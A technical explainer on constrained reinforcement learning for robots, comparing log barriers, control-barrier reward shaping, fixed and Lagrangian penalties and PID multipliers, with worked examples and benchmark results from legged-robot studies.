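When the rest of an episode would bring positive reward, the risk of ending it early can reinforce a barrier. The one-legged hopping robot in *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* learned to do front flips with relaxed barriers on its joint angles, joint speeds and gear load. The barrier alone was not enough to protect the gears, because a landing impact is so brief that reward over the rest of the episode could outweigh the penalty for an occasional overload. The researchers therefore also ended the episode with a probability of 50% whenever the load passed a critical threshold.

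In hardware tests without these load measures, a gear in the ankle broke on the second flip. With them, the robot completed eight flips without a failure, and the estimated peak torque on the gear fell from about 21 to 17 newton-metres. The tests don't separate the effect of the barrier from that of the termination rule, but they suggest that a per-step penalty can be too weak when damage can happen in an instant.

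Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, turn the barrier itself into a probability of termination. Their method, DeCap, does nothing until a quantity reaches 70% of its limit. Let u rise from 0 at that point to 1 at the limit. The log barrier −log(1 − u) would become infinite at the limit, so they compress it into

p × [1 − (1 − u)²]

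where p is 0.5 for the arms and 0.25 for the legs and waist. At 85% of an arm's limit, the probability is 0.375, and at the limit it is 0.5. Beyond the limit, it rises further with the size of the violation. Unlike a log barrier, this curve is steepest where it begins and flat as it reaches the limit.

In simulation, DeCap exceeded the limits on leg acceleration at 0.16% of steps, compared with 3.22% for Panchal and colleagues' own version of IPO. Most of the improvement in the arms came from using separate limits for the upper and lower body. The average change in the arms' commands was 1.57 rad/s with IPO, 0.83 with separate limits but no penalty before the limit, and 0.65 with the full method. Starting the penalty at 50% of the limit raised violations of the arm-acceleration limit from 0.10% to 3.5% of steps.

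### Rewards based on control barrier functions

In control theory, "barrier" has another meaning. A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. If the system starts in the safe region and its movement always satisfies

ḣ + a h ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and a is a positive constant, it never leaves. The condition allows a fast approach to the boundary from far away and only a slow one from nearby.

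In *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) add the left-hand side, ḣ + a h, to the reward. They test two choices of h, neither of which contains a logarithm. The quadratic one peaks in the middle of the permitted range, and the exponential one is nearly flat inside the range and drops steeply outside it.

For a quantity s that must stay between −1 and 1, the quadratic version is h = 1 − s². With a = 1, it compares with a two-sided log barrier as follows:

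| State | Shaping reward ḣ + h | Log barrier, log(1 − s) + log(1 + s) |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.9, moving outwards at 0.5 | −0.71 | −1.66 |
| s = 0.9, moving back at 0.5 | +1.09 | −1.66 |
| s = 1, not moving | 0 | −∞ |

The shaping reward depends on the direction of movement, so it can be lower for moving toward the limit even before the state gets close. But it stays finite at the limit, so a large enough task reward can outweigh it there. It is also positive for a motionless state inside the range, so it acts as a survival bonus, whereas a log barrier might make falling attractive.

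The rate term ḣ mostly affects the timing of the feedback. Without discounting, the changes in h over an episode add up to the difference between its first and last values. This is close to potential-based shaping, which rewards the learner for changes in some function of the state. According to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), this leaves the best policy unchanged if episodes never end, or always end where the function is zero. Otherwise, the function's value at the final state can change the best policy. The term a h does not cancel, and the learner receives it for as long as it stays inside the range.

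Rewarding the agent for ḣ + a h does not enforce the condition, and Nilaksh and colleagues state that their method gives no safety guarantee. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) classifies all barrier terms in the reward as soft constraints. It warns that violations remain likely early in training, and that a badly chosen weight on these terms can fail to prevent violations or make the policy too cautious.

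Nilaksh and colleagues applied the shaping reward to joint angles and ran each simulated task with ten random seeds. On a simulated humanoid, learning was 1.56 times faster with the exponential version than with the original reward, and the humanoid needed about half the energy to reach the same kinetic energy. On a real four-legged Go1 robot, the policy trained with shaping walked smoothly and followed commands, while one trained twice as long on the original reward fell. They chose the shaping parameters by grid search and compared shaping only with the unshaped reward, so the experiments do not show whether it works better than a log barrier or a simple penalty on the same joint angles.

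## How are the scale and offset of the barrier chosen?

A log barrier's scale is the weight 1/t in front of the logarithm, and its offset is the position of the limit from which the learner measures slack. Papers use many symbols for the weight, and a larger value sharpens the barrier in some papers and softens it in others.

| Barrier weight | Where | To sharpen the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t | Liu and colleagues (IPO); Kim, Oh and colleagues | Raise t |
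| 1/τ | Yang and colleagues | Raise τ |
| μ | Toussaint | Lower μ |
| η | Ni and Kamgarpour | Lower η |
| κ | OmniSafe's version of IPO | Lower κ |
| α | Kim, Lee and Park (relaxed barrier) | Lower α, and δ at least as fast |
| σ | Agnihotri (relaxed barrier) | Lower σ, which also sets δ = σ² |

Other papers use the same letters differently. Milosevic and colleagues use κ for the coefficient of an ordinary penalty, and Panchal and colleagues use it for an exponent that shapes a curve. In *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (2021), κ with a subscript b is the distance at which a relaxed barrier stops being a logarithm. Yang and colleagues use η for the weight on an exploration bonus.

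Signs vary too. Many papers write a constraint as g ≤ 0, where g is the cost minus the limit, so the slack is −g and the barrier contains log(−g). Papers that minimise also put a minus sign in front of the logarithm. The IPO paper's text adds log(−g)/t to an objective that the learner maximises, but a figure caption gives the barrier as −log(−g)/t, which would reward the policy for approaching the limit. A formula has the right sign if a very small slack makes the barrier term a large negative number when the learner maximises the objective, or a large positive one when it minimises.

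### From a margin to a value of t

Suppose that, near the limit, each extra unit of cost would earn λ more reward. The barrier charges 1/(tz) for that unit, where z is the slack. While the charge is below λ, the policy gains by moving closer to the limit, and once the charge is above λ, it gains by backing away. The policy settles where the two are equal:

z = 1/(tλ), or t = 1/(λz)

If λ = 5 and the designer wants a margin of 0.02, then t = 1/(5 × 0.02) = 10. The margin lowers the reward by 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, which equals 1/t. At t = 100, the margin would be only 0.002.

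The rule is most accurate for small margins, because λ then hardly changes between the policy's cost and the limit. For example, suppose the reward is 10C − 2.5C² for a cost of C and the limit is 1, so λ at the limit is 5. At t = 10, the rule gives a margin of 0.02, and the true margin is 0.0196. At t = 0.5, the rule gives 0.4, but the true margin is 0.31.

The reward in λ must have the same units as the learner's objective. IPO uses the average advantage per step instead of the return, so λ must be multiplied by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a λ of 5 units of return per unit of cost becomes 0.05, and the margin of 0.02 requires t = 1,000 instead of 10.

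A trial run avoids this conversion. The designer trains with any reasonable t, measures the final slack z, and calculates λ = 1/(tz). If a run at t = 50 settles at a slack of 0.004, λ is 5 in the learner's own units, and t = 10 will give a slack of about 0.02. This takes fewer runs than the binary search that Liu and colleagues recommend, but it works only if the trial run has converged and its slack estimate is accurate.

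With several constraints, a shared t gives the smallest margin to the constraint that reduces reward the most. At t = 10, a constraint with λ = 5 gets a margin of 0.02 and one with λ = 0.5 gets 0.2, but there is no reason the first should need less protection. To choose each margin separately, a designer can give each constraint its own weight, equal to its λ times the desired margin.

### What a change of units does

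Suppose a robot arm may press with at most 50 newtons and now presses with 40. Its slack is 10 in newtons and 0.01 in kilonewtons. For any slack z and conversion factor k,

log(kz) = log k + log z

With a return-level barrier, changing the unit only adds a constant to the objective, so the gradient and the best policy stay the same. With a linear penalty, changing the unit changes the size of the penalty relative to the reward. For a force of 40 newtons, a penalty of 0.1 times the force is 4 in newtons but 0.004 in kilonewtons, so a designer who switches to kilonewtons has to multiply the weight by 1,000 to keep the same balance with reward.

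Modifying the logarithm can break this property. Kim, Oh and colleagues standardise their cost advantages, which removes the unit from the cost gradient but not from the slack. Recording a height in centimetres instead of metres would then make the weight on that cost 100 times smaller, without making the cost gradient 100 times larger to compensate.

Yang and colleagues' linear extension also depends on the unit of cost. Their barrier becomes a straight line when the slack is below 1/τ², which is 0.0025 at their default τ of 20. In their speed-limit tasks, an episode's cost is the number of steps on which a simulated robot goes too fast, and the cost limits range from 250 to 465. The weight on cost is 0.05 with a slack of one step and 20 outside the cost limit. If cost were instead the share of an episode's 1,000 steps on which the robot goes too fast, the same formula would put a weight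 of only 0.02 on each extra step outside the cost limit.

The relaxed barrier keeps the property if δ is scaled by the same factor as the slack, because B(kz; kδ) = log k + B(z; δ). For HOUND's body height, δ is 0.04 metres. If a programmer switched the heights to centimetres but left δ at 0.04, the quadratic would begin 0.4 millimetres from the limit instead of 4 centimetres, and the slope of the penalty at the limit would rise from 5 to 500 per metre.

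Changing the scale of the reward moves the solution, even with a true logarithm. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies λ by 10 and divides the margin by 10. At t = 10, the vehicle's speed would rise from 0.9 to 0.99 unless the designer divided t by 10.

### Where the barrier stands

The simplest choice is to put the barrier at the true limit and accept whatever margin t produces. This suits a limit that is already cautious, such as a motor rating well below the point of damage. If the limit is exact, the designer can put the barrier inside it.

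How far inside the limit to put the barrier depends partly on noise. The delivery robot's limit is 0.5, meaning that someone has to step out of its way on at most half its trips. If its true cost is exactly 0.5, someone will have to step aside on 41 or fewer trips in a batch of 100 only about 4% of the time. A policy that appears to satisfy a barrier at 0.41 is therefore unlikely to be breaking the true limit. With 400 trips per batch, a barrier at about 0.455 gives the same protection.

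With the barrier at 0.41, most estimates that cross it are harmless because the policy is still within the actual limit. The estimates are as noisy as before, so some will still fall on the wrong side of the barrier, and the learner still needs a relaxed barrier or some other repair when they do.

A margin that looks adequate in training may be too small in testing, as the results of Yang and colleagues show. They fixed τ at 20 and trained four speed-limited robots, which finished with average costs 4 to 6% below the limit. When they tested the trained policies with ten new random seeds, the costs were 12 to 18 steps per episode higher. Two robots ended slightly over the limit, at 252.5 against 250 and 465.9 against 465. These excesses are smaller than the uncertainty in the averages, but most of the margin had gone. Yang and colleagues also trained with limits set at 25, 50 and 75% of an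 unconstrained learner's cost, and report that the method met all of them, so a designer can get a larger margin by setting a lower limit.

Sometimes the barrier has to use a looser limit than the one the designer wants. Suppose the cost is 1 whenever a joint leaves its permitted range and 0 otherwise, and the joint should never leave it. With a limit of 0, no policy has positive slack. Kim, Oh and colleagues set the limit at 0.025 instead, noting that a limit of 0 is hard to meet in a random environment. The barrier kept the policy well below this limit. In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, their four-legged robot Raibo had costs of 0.007 for joint angle, 0.001 for joint speed and 0.002 for torque.

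The barrier can also move during training, as the receding penalty of Milosevic and colleagues does. In their experiments, an update can use up 5% of the remaining slack before the penalty begins, so 45 such updates would use up 90% of the original slack. Their policies did not always use this allowance. The method met the cost limit of 25 on six of the eight tasks tested, and average costs on those six ranged from 1 to 20.

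### A limit that follows the policy

Kim, Oh and colleagues move the limit for a different reason. They use IPO, and their untrained policies break many of their eleven constraints. Before each update, they replace the limit d with

max(d, C + αd)

where C is the current policy's cost and α is a small positive number. If the policy breaks the limit, the temporary limit is slightly above its current cost, which gives it a slack of αd. As the cost falls, the temporary limit follows it down until it reaches d.

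For example, suppose the vehicle starts at a speed of 1.3, with a true limit of 1, t = 10, α = 0.05 and a step size of 0.1. The slope of the objective is the reward's slope, 1, minus the weight on cost.

| Update | Speed | Limit used | Slack | Weight on cost | Slope | Next speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.35 | 0.05 | 2 | −1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 2 | −1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.15 | 0.05 | 2 | −1 | 1.0 |
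| 4 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 2 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The vehicle is back inside the limit after four updates, at exactly the speed the slack rule predicts for t = 10. The objective included the reward throughout, and with many constraints the learner would reduce all the violations at once.

The table also shows that the barrier can be too weak to enforce the limit. Since the slack is never less than αd, the weight on cost at the start of an update is at most 1/(tαd). Outside the limit, the barrier therefore acts like a linear penalty with that weight, however large the violation. If λ is greater than this weight, the policy moves outwards. With α = 0.2, the weight in this example is at most 0.5, and the vehicle accelerates past the limit even if it starts inside. To prevent this, the margin 1/(tλ) must be larger than the widening αd.

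The rule also requires the limit d to be positive. Kim, Oh and colleagues express foot clearance as a negative cost with a negative limit, so that lifting the feet higher lowers the cost. With a negative d, the formula would set the temporary limit below the current cost, making the slack negative. Using the absolute value of d when widening the limit fixes this.

### The sensitivity tests

Kim, Oh and colleagues trained Raibo with t and α each set to ten times and one tenth of their standard values. The table covers two of the eleven constraints. Orthogonal velocity is body motion in directions the operator did not command, and the joint-angle cost is the share of joint readings outside the permitted range.

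| Setting | tα | Orthogonal velocity (limit 0.35) | Joint-angle cost (limit 0.025) | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 100, α = 0.02 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.015 | Standard setting |
| t = 1,000, α = 0.02 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.023 | Weak push towards the limits |
| t = 100, α = 0.2 | 20 | 0.44 | 0.015 | Weak push towards the limits |
| t = 10, α = 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.004 | Poor tracking of commands |
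| t = 100, α = 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.015 | Small updates early in training |

The two settings that broke a limit have the same value of tα, so they have the same ceiling on the weight, ten times lower than in the standard setting. They also ended with almost the same orthogonal velocity. The orthogonal velocity constraint has the largest limit of the eleven and therefore the lowest ceiling, which may be why these settings broke that limit and not the others.

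The two settings with tα = 0.2 also share a ceiling but gave very different policies, because α has no effect once a policy is well inside its limits, and t alone determines the margin. With t = 10, the robot kept far from every limit. It lifted its feet 14 centimetres when 7 would have been enough, and it followed speed commands less well. With α = 0.002, it ended with nearly the same costs as in the standard setting. Training could be slower, though, because the algorithm shortens any proposed update that would cross the temporary limit. When that limit is only 0.2% of d above the current cost, updates must be small.

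The joint-angle margins shrink from 0.021 to 0.010 to 0.002 as t rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If λ is constant, the slack rule predicts a tenfold fall at each step. The first fall is smaller partly because this cost cannot go below zero, so the margin at t = 10 could not have exceeded 0.025.

Kim, Oh and colleagues used t = 100 and α = 0.02 for all seven robots, which weigh from 11 to 135 kilograms. They conclude that the settings carry over well once a designer has found suitable values. Standardising the reward advantages probably helps, because it removes differences in reward scale between robots. The widening αd also scales with each limit. But the robots all had the same basic task and mostly the same limits, so the result is only weak evidence that these values would suit a different kind of problem.

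Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested four values of τ. Reward and cost both rose with τ, and the choice of τ had a larger effect on harder tasks.

### Fixed or rising sharpness

The classical barrier method raises t in rounds, but most deep reinforcement learning work keeps it fixed, including that of Liu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Kim, Oh and colleagues. Kim, Lee and Park differ from Hauser and Saccon in keeping both α and δ constant. They do so because it simplifies training and works well enough for guiding a robot's style of movement.

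Increasing t in rounds has other drawbacks in reinforcement learning. The classical method ends each round when the solver has nearly maximised the objective for the current t. A reinforcement learner can't reliably tell when this has happened, because its return fluctuates from batch to batch and may plateau for a long time before rising again. The last rounds also need the most training, often for a small gain in reward.

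A schedule makes more sense when the right final value of t would make the barrier too sharp at the start of training, as it did in *CLARA*. Agnihotri's schedule for language models also starts with a gentle barrier and ends with one close to a hard constraint.

A designer who only wants to recover the lost reward can move the barrier instead of sharpening it. At t = 10, the vehicle settles 0.1 below the barrier, so putting the barrier at 1.1 makes it settle at exactly 1, without the smaller steps that a sharper barrier needs. This requires an estimate of λ from a trial run, and it removes the margin that protects against noise.

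Standardising the reward advantages changes the effective barrier weight during training, even if t is fixed. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation s has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the barrier weight by s, so the margin becomes s/(tλ). If s halves as the policy improves, the margin halves too.

The more sophisticated recent schedules are for problems with known formulas. *Hippo* (2026), a solver that plans trajectories, recalculates the barrier weight μ at every iteration. It computes a trial step with μ = 0 and checks how much the step would shrink the products of slacks and multipliers, which all equal μ at a barrier solution. It then sets μ to the current average product times the cube of the fraction that would remain. If the average product is 0.1 and the trial step would cut the products to a tenth of their size, the new μ is 0.1 × 0.1³ = 0.0001.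 If the step would leave 90%, the new μ is 0.073, so the barrier stays soft until a trial step would shrink the products further.

The trial step in *Hippo* requires only some extra arithmetic. A reinforcement learner would have to run a trial policy for a batch of episodes to get the same information, and the noise in its slack estimates would carry over into μ.

*Reinforcement learning for adaptive interior point methods in convex quadratic programming* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to tune a solver, rather than using a barrier to constrain reinforcement learning. The problems have a quadratic objective and linear constraints. At each stage, a policy receives the current barrier parameter, the accuracy required of the inner calculation, and the residuals, which measure how far the current point is from meeting the conditions for a solution. The policy then outputs factors that multiply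 the solver's settings. It replaces a schedule that an expert would tune by hand, but the solver still has exact formulas for the constraints.

In constrained reinforcement learning, recent adaptive schemes mostly adjust penalties other than log barriers. Milosevic and colleagues change their penalty coefficient linearly during training. In one version of Belouadah and colleagues' method, the strength of a correction is the violation divided by the limit, capped at 1. A cost of 30 against a limit of 25 gives a strength of 0.2, and changing the unit of cost doesn't change this. The correction is zero when the cost is within the limit, so unlike a log barrier, it creates no margin. They combine the correction with a Lagrange multiplier.

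## How does a barrier compare with fixed and Lagrangian penalties?

Any penalty method has to weight cost against reward. A fixed penalty sets the weight before training, a Lagrangian method learns it from violations, and a barrier calculates it from the slack. The three are easy to compare on the vehicle that earns reward x at speed x and must keep x at most 1, because the correct weight is known to be 1.

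### The vehicle under four penalties

| Penalty | Objective | Best speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price on all speed | x − wx | As fast as possible if w < 1, as slow as possible if w > 1 |
| Quadratic penalty on the excess | x − (w/2) max(0, x − 1)² | 1 + 1/w |
| Linear penalty on the excess | x − w max(0, x − 1) | 1, if w > 1 |
| Log barrier | x + (1/t) log(1 − x) | 1 − 1/t |

The first row is the usual way to include a cost in a reward function. At w = 0.9 the vehicle still gains 0.1 per unit of speed, so it accelerates forever, and at w = 1.1 it stops. Most tasks respond less abruptly to w, because each extra unit of cost earns less reward than the one before. The designer still has to use trial and error to find the weight w that puts the policy at the limit.

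A quadratic penalty lets the vehicle settle above the limit, whereas a barrier keeps it below. Above the limit, the slope of the objective with the quadratic penalty is 1 − w(x − 1), which is zero at x = 1 + 1/w. With w = 10 the vehicle settles at 1.1, while a barrier with t = 10 holds it at 0.9. Both penalties have the correct slope of 1 at these points. Belouadah and colleagues note that a quadratic penalty generally matches the constrained problem only as its weight goes to infinity.

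A linear penalty on the excess can give the exact answer at a finite weight. The slope of the vehicle's objective is 1 below the limit and 1 − w above it, so the best speed is exactly 1 for any w above 1. Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) adds this penalty to PPO's objective. Belouadah and colleagues state that the penalty is exact when the weight is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. The weight should be strictly larger, because at w = 1 the vehicle's objective is x − (x − 1) = 1 at every speed above the limit, the same as at the limit.

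It is also hard to stay at the exact solution during training. With w = 5 and a step size of 0.1, a vehicle at 0.95 moves to 1.05, where the slope is −4, and then drops to 0.65. Four more updates bring it back to 1.05, and the cycle repeats. It is over the limit on one update in five, so the average penalty slope is 5 × 1/5 = 1, which is correct. With w = 20, it would drop to −0.85 and need 19 updates to return. A larger weight makes violations rarer but each correction larger. A smaller step size makes the swings smaller.

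### A multiplier that circles its target

A Lagrangian method adjusts the price during training. For the vehicle, the Lagrangian is

L(x, λ) = x − λ(x − 1)

The learner changes x to increase L, and a second update changes λ to reduce it. With a step size of 0.1 for both, each update computes

new x = x + 0.1(1 − λ)

new λ = max(0, λ + 0.1(x − 1))

using the old values on the right. Nothing changes at x = 1 and λ = 1, which are the correct speed and price. From other starting points, the pair circles around them:

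| Update | Speed x | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.01 | 0.46 |
| 32 | 1.59 | 1.03 |
| 47 | 1.02 | 1.63 |
| 63 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

The multiplier starts at the right value but falls while the vehicle is below its limit. When the vehicle reaches the limit, the multiplier is only 0.46 and the vehicle is still accelerating. The multiplier then rises for as long as the speed is above 1, and overshoots the right value.

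Each update multiplies the squared distance from the target by 1 + 0.1² = 1.01. The path therefore spirals outward, growing 37% wider with each full circle of about 63 updates. Smaller steps slow the spiral, and infinitely small ones would trace a closed circle. The growth stops once the multiplier starts reaching its minimum of zero, but by then the vehicle reaches a speed of about 2.1 on every circle.

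This case is hard because the reward rises linearly with speed. If the reward flattens as the vehicle speeds up, its curvature pulls the speed back towards the target. The spiral near the target turns inward once that curvature exceeds the step size of 0.1.

### Damping the oscillation

An engineer would recognise the ordinary multiplier update as integral control, because λ depends on the running sum of past excesses. Belouadah and colleagues describe a method that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel introduced in 2020, which adds the other two terms of a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, a standard device for holding a quantity such as temperature steady. If Δₖ is the excess C − d at update k, the multiplier is

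λₖ = max(0, K_P Δₖ + K_I (Δ₀ + … + Δₖ) + K_D max(0, Δₖ − Δₖ₋₁))

The proportional term K_P Δₖ depends only on the current excess, so it starts to fall as soon as the cost does, even while the running sum is still growing. Adding this term to the vehicle's multiplier, with K_P = 1, turns the outward spiral into an inward one. From the same start, the speed peaks at 1.17 instead of 1.59, dips to 0.97 and settles at 1. The derivative term raises the multiplier whenever the cost is increasing, even while it is within the limit, so a PID multiplier can respond before a violation.

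The proportional term is also the slope of a quadratic penalty. Augmented Lagrangian methods make this explicit by combining a multiplier with a quadratic, so that the price on cost is

max(0, λ + ρ(C − d))

With λ = 1 and ρ = 10, the penalty starts to rise at a speed of 0.9, and its slope reaches 1 exactly at the limit. Like a barrier, it takes effect before the limit, but it leaves no permanent margin once λ is correct. If λ is still 0.8, the vehicle settles at a speed of 1.02, whereas under the plain Lagrangian it would accelerate indefinitely.

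Belouadah and colleagues measured how many training epochs (20,000 steps each) several such methods took to meet a cost limit again after breaking it. PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with the ordinary multiplier update, took 5 to 26 epochs on average, depending on the task. An augmented Lagrangian method, APPO, took 3 to 5. With the gains they used, the damped PID version recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the nine tasks, but it also broke the limit more often on seven. On two tasks where a robot must reach a goal, its returns were about 6, against 22 and 28 for PPO-Lagrangian.

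### Why the right price can give the wrong policy

Lagrangian methods have a strong theoretical result behind them. For a given multiplier, let D(λ) be the largest value that any policy can achieve on

J(π) + λ(d − C(π))

The best feasible policy has zero or positive slack, so D(λ) is never less than that policy's return. The duality gap is the difference between the smallest D(λ) and this return. For a CMDP, the gap is zero as long as some policy has positive slack on every limit. This is because reward and cost are linear in a policy's occupancy measure, which makes the problem a linear program. The m/t bound holds for the same reason.

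Without randomisation, there can be a duality gap. Suppose a robot can take a slow route with reward 0 and cost 0, or a fast one with reward 1 and cost 2, and the cost limit is 1. If it must always take the same route, only the slow one is feasible, so the best return is 0. But D(λ) is the larger of λ and 1 − λ, which has a minimum of 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. If the robot can instead choose the fast route with probability p, the best choice is p = 0.5, which gives a return of 0.5 and removes the gap.

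At the correct price of 0.5, however, the Lagrangian is

p + 0.5(1 − 2p) = 0.5

for every p. Always taking the fast route, at twice the permitted cost, is as good as tossing the coin. At a slightly lower price the fast route is strictly best, and at a slightly higher one the slow route is. A learner whose multiplier hovers around 0.5 keeps switching between them, and training may stop on either.

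The average over training is better behaved. Each update raises the multiplier by at least the step size β times the current excess. After n updates, the average excess is therefore at most

(final λ − initial λ) / (βn)

For the circling vehicle, λ never rises above about 2.2. After 1,000 updates, the vehicle's average speed is at most 1.012, although its speed repeatedly reaches 2.1. A designer can use this by saving the policies from training and picking one at random at the start of each episode, so the expected cost equals their average cost. Deploying only the last policy does not give this guarantee.

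A barrier does not have this ambiguity, because the logarithm makes its objective curved. For the two routes, p + (1/t) log(1 − 2p) has a single maximum at p = 0.5 − 1/t. At t = 10, the robot takes the fast route 40% of the time, and its expected cost is 0.8.

The zero duality gap is also less useful when the policy is a neural network. D(λ) is a maximum over all policies, but a policy-gradient learner may find only a local maximum, even with the optimal multiplier.

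### Reacting before or after a violation

The correct Lagrange multiplier often changes as a policy improves. Suppose the vehicle learns to get a reward of 3 per unit of speed instead of 1, so the multiplier must rise from 1 to 3. With a step size of 0.1, an ordinary multiplier rises by 2 only after violations that add up to 20, such as 40 updates at 0.5 over the limit. A larger step size reduces this total but makes the oscillation worse.

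A barrier penalty gets steeper as the vehicle nears the limit, before any violation occurs. At t = 10 and with a step size of 0.02, the vehicle goes from 0.90 to 0.94 and then to 0.967, where the penalty's slope is 3, and stops. This only works if the steps are small. With the step size of 0.1 from the earlier examples, the first update would put the vehicle at 1.1, which is past the limit.

The barrier's disadvantages are that it leaves a permanent margin and that the designer must choose the weight 1/t, which sets the size of that margin. A Lagrangian method also requires choosing the multiplier's starting value and step size, but if training converges, these affect only how the policy reaches its final cost, not what that cost is.

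Yang and colleagues argue for their method, PCPO, mainly on the grounds that it reacts early. They go too far in saying that a Lagrangian method imposes no penalty near the limit until the policy crosses it. That is true of P3O's linear penalty, but once a Lagrangian multiplier has reached 1, the penalty is 1 per unit of speed whether the vehicle is moving at 0.5 or 1.5. The multiplier does not respond to the vehicle getting closer to the limit.

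PCPO uses the log barrier with the linear extension, which keeps the penalty finite outside the limit. It also pays an exploration bonus, which switches on when the slack is small. The bonus grows with

|cost advantage| / ((1 − γ) × slack)

Because the bonus uses an absolute value, an action that sharply raises cost earns as large a bonus as one that sharply lowers it. The bonus encourages the learner to try actions that affect the constraint, but only the barrier favors the ones that lower cost. The bonus also loosens the m/t guarantee by up to the largest bonus the learner could receive.

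Yang and colleagues compared PCPO with six other methods on speed-limited robots, with six runs each. The table gives return followed by cost for three of the methods. TRPO-Lagrangian combines TRPO with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier.

| Robot (cost limit) | PCPO | IPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,342 / 239 | 1,096 / 247 | 1,307 / 259 |
| Walker (333) | 3,572 / 313 | 3,138 / 344 | 2,785 / 295 |
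| Ant (465) | 3,752 / 449 | 3,966 / 505 | 3,444 / 467 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,747 / 432 | 3,835 / 476 | 3,303 / 515 |

PCPO met every limit, while the other two each missed three. It was also much steadier than TRPO-Lagrangian. On HalfCheetah, the 95% confidence interval for cost was ±16 for PCPO and ±294 for TRPO-Lagrangian. These results support acting early, although the bonus may account for part of the difference. The paper also makes the theoretical claim that PCPO's total violations fall below those of Lagrangian methods by an amount that grows without bound as training continues. This cannot hold for every problem, because neither method would have any violations on a task where the limit never matters.

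Belouadah and colleagues instead speed up the reaction after a violation. Their method, CSPO, keeps an ordinary multiplier and adds a quadratic penalty on the excess, divided by the squared length of the cost gradient. For example, suppose the cost is speed and the policy's only parameter is a throttle θ. If the speed is 10θ instead of θ, the gradient is ten times larger, and each change in the throttle has ten times the effect. A plain quadratic penalty would therefore change the speed by 100 times as much for the same excess. CSPO's division cancels this factor, so a correction of a given strength removes the same share of the excess in either case.

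In the paper's benchmark, CSPO kept average cost within the limit of 25 on all nine tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on four and IPO on eight. On HalfCheetah, however, the PID method also met the limit and had a higher return than CSPO, 2,798 compared with 2,008. IPO used one penalty factor, 10, for every task, whereas CSPO used one correction strength for the running robots and another for the navigation tasks.

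### Three comparisons on legged robots

Kim, Oh and colleagues tested their version of IPO against P3O on the four-legged robot Raibo, with all eleven constraints. IPO earned more reward and stayed further inside eight of the eleven limits:

| | IPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward (higher is better) | −0.242 | −0.271 |
| Ability to cross rough terrain (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Joint-angle cost (limit 0.025) | 0.015 | 0.025 |
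| Orthogonal velocity (limit 0.35) | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Foot speed on contact (limit 0.2) | 0.15 | 0.20 |

P3O's policy ended at the edge of several limits and sometimes exceeded them, because its penalty disappears as soon as the policy is inside. A CMDP does not treat ending at the edge as a fault. P3O also doesn't require a margin inside the limits, so its best policy should earn at least as much reward as IPO's, and its lower reward must come from training. Kim, Oh and colleagues attribute IPO's higher reward to the barrier's gradient inside the limit, which, for instance, keeps discouraging foot slippage after the slippage constraint is met. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the gradient's effect.

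The measured time for CPO's optimisation step grew in proportion to the number of constraints, because each constraint adds another unknown and another large system of equations to solve. IPO's time hardly changed, and P3O's was similar. This advantage over CPO matters with eleven constraints, but it comes from first-order updates, which ordinary Lagrangian methods can also use.

A study of humanoid walking reached the opposite conclusion about barriers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, trained BRUCE, a robot 70 cm tall, to walk at 0.1 metres per second on at most 60 joules per 24-second episode. A second constraint required its left and right legs to move symmetrically. They ran each method with ten random seeds:

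- PPO-Lagrangian settled at the 60-joule limit, and the robot stayed up for nearly the full episode.
- P3O met both limits but took longer to converge.
- IPO missed the energy limit with a barrier weight of 1. With a weight of 10 it met the limit, but episodes became shorter.
- CRPO, which works only on reducing cost whenever the policy breaks a limit, met both limits but trained unstably.

Huang and colleagues also tried the usual approach of subtracting weighted energy use from the reward. None of the weights they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1, worked well, because low weights barely reduced energy use and high ones made the robot fall. On the real robot, the PPO-Lagrangian policy used 1.7 watts, compared with 3.9 watts for the policy trained with an energy penalty.

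Adding limits on foot height, foot speed on contact and self-collision shortened episodes for PPO-Lagrangian, IPO and P3O. The multiplier kept only part of its advantage under these harder constraints. PPO-Lagrangian handled the foot-speed limit better than the other two, but all three failed on self-collision.

Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, compared five algorithms on ANYmal C, a four-legged robot that had to keep its joint speeds below 6 radians per second. They tried up to five settings of each algorithm, and the table shows the best one. FOCOPS calculates an ideal next policy and then fits the network to it.

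| Method | Reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without the constraint | 24.96 | 533 |
| P3O | 24.13 | 0.96 |
| P3O with normalised cost advantages | 24.13 | 0.49 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.68 | 0.99 |
| IPO with normalised cost advantages | 24.67 | 1.33 |
| CRPO | 22.28 | 0.96 |
| FOCOPS | 22.65 | 15.82 |

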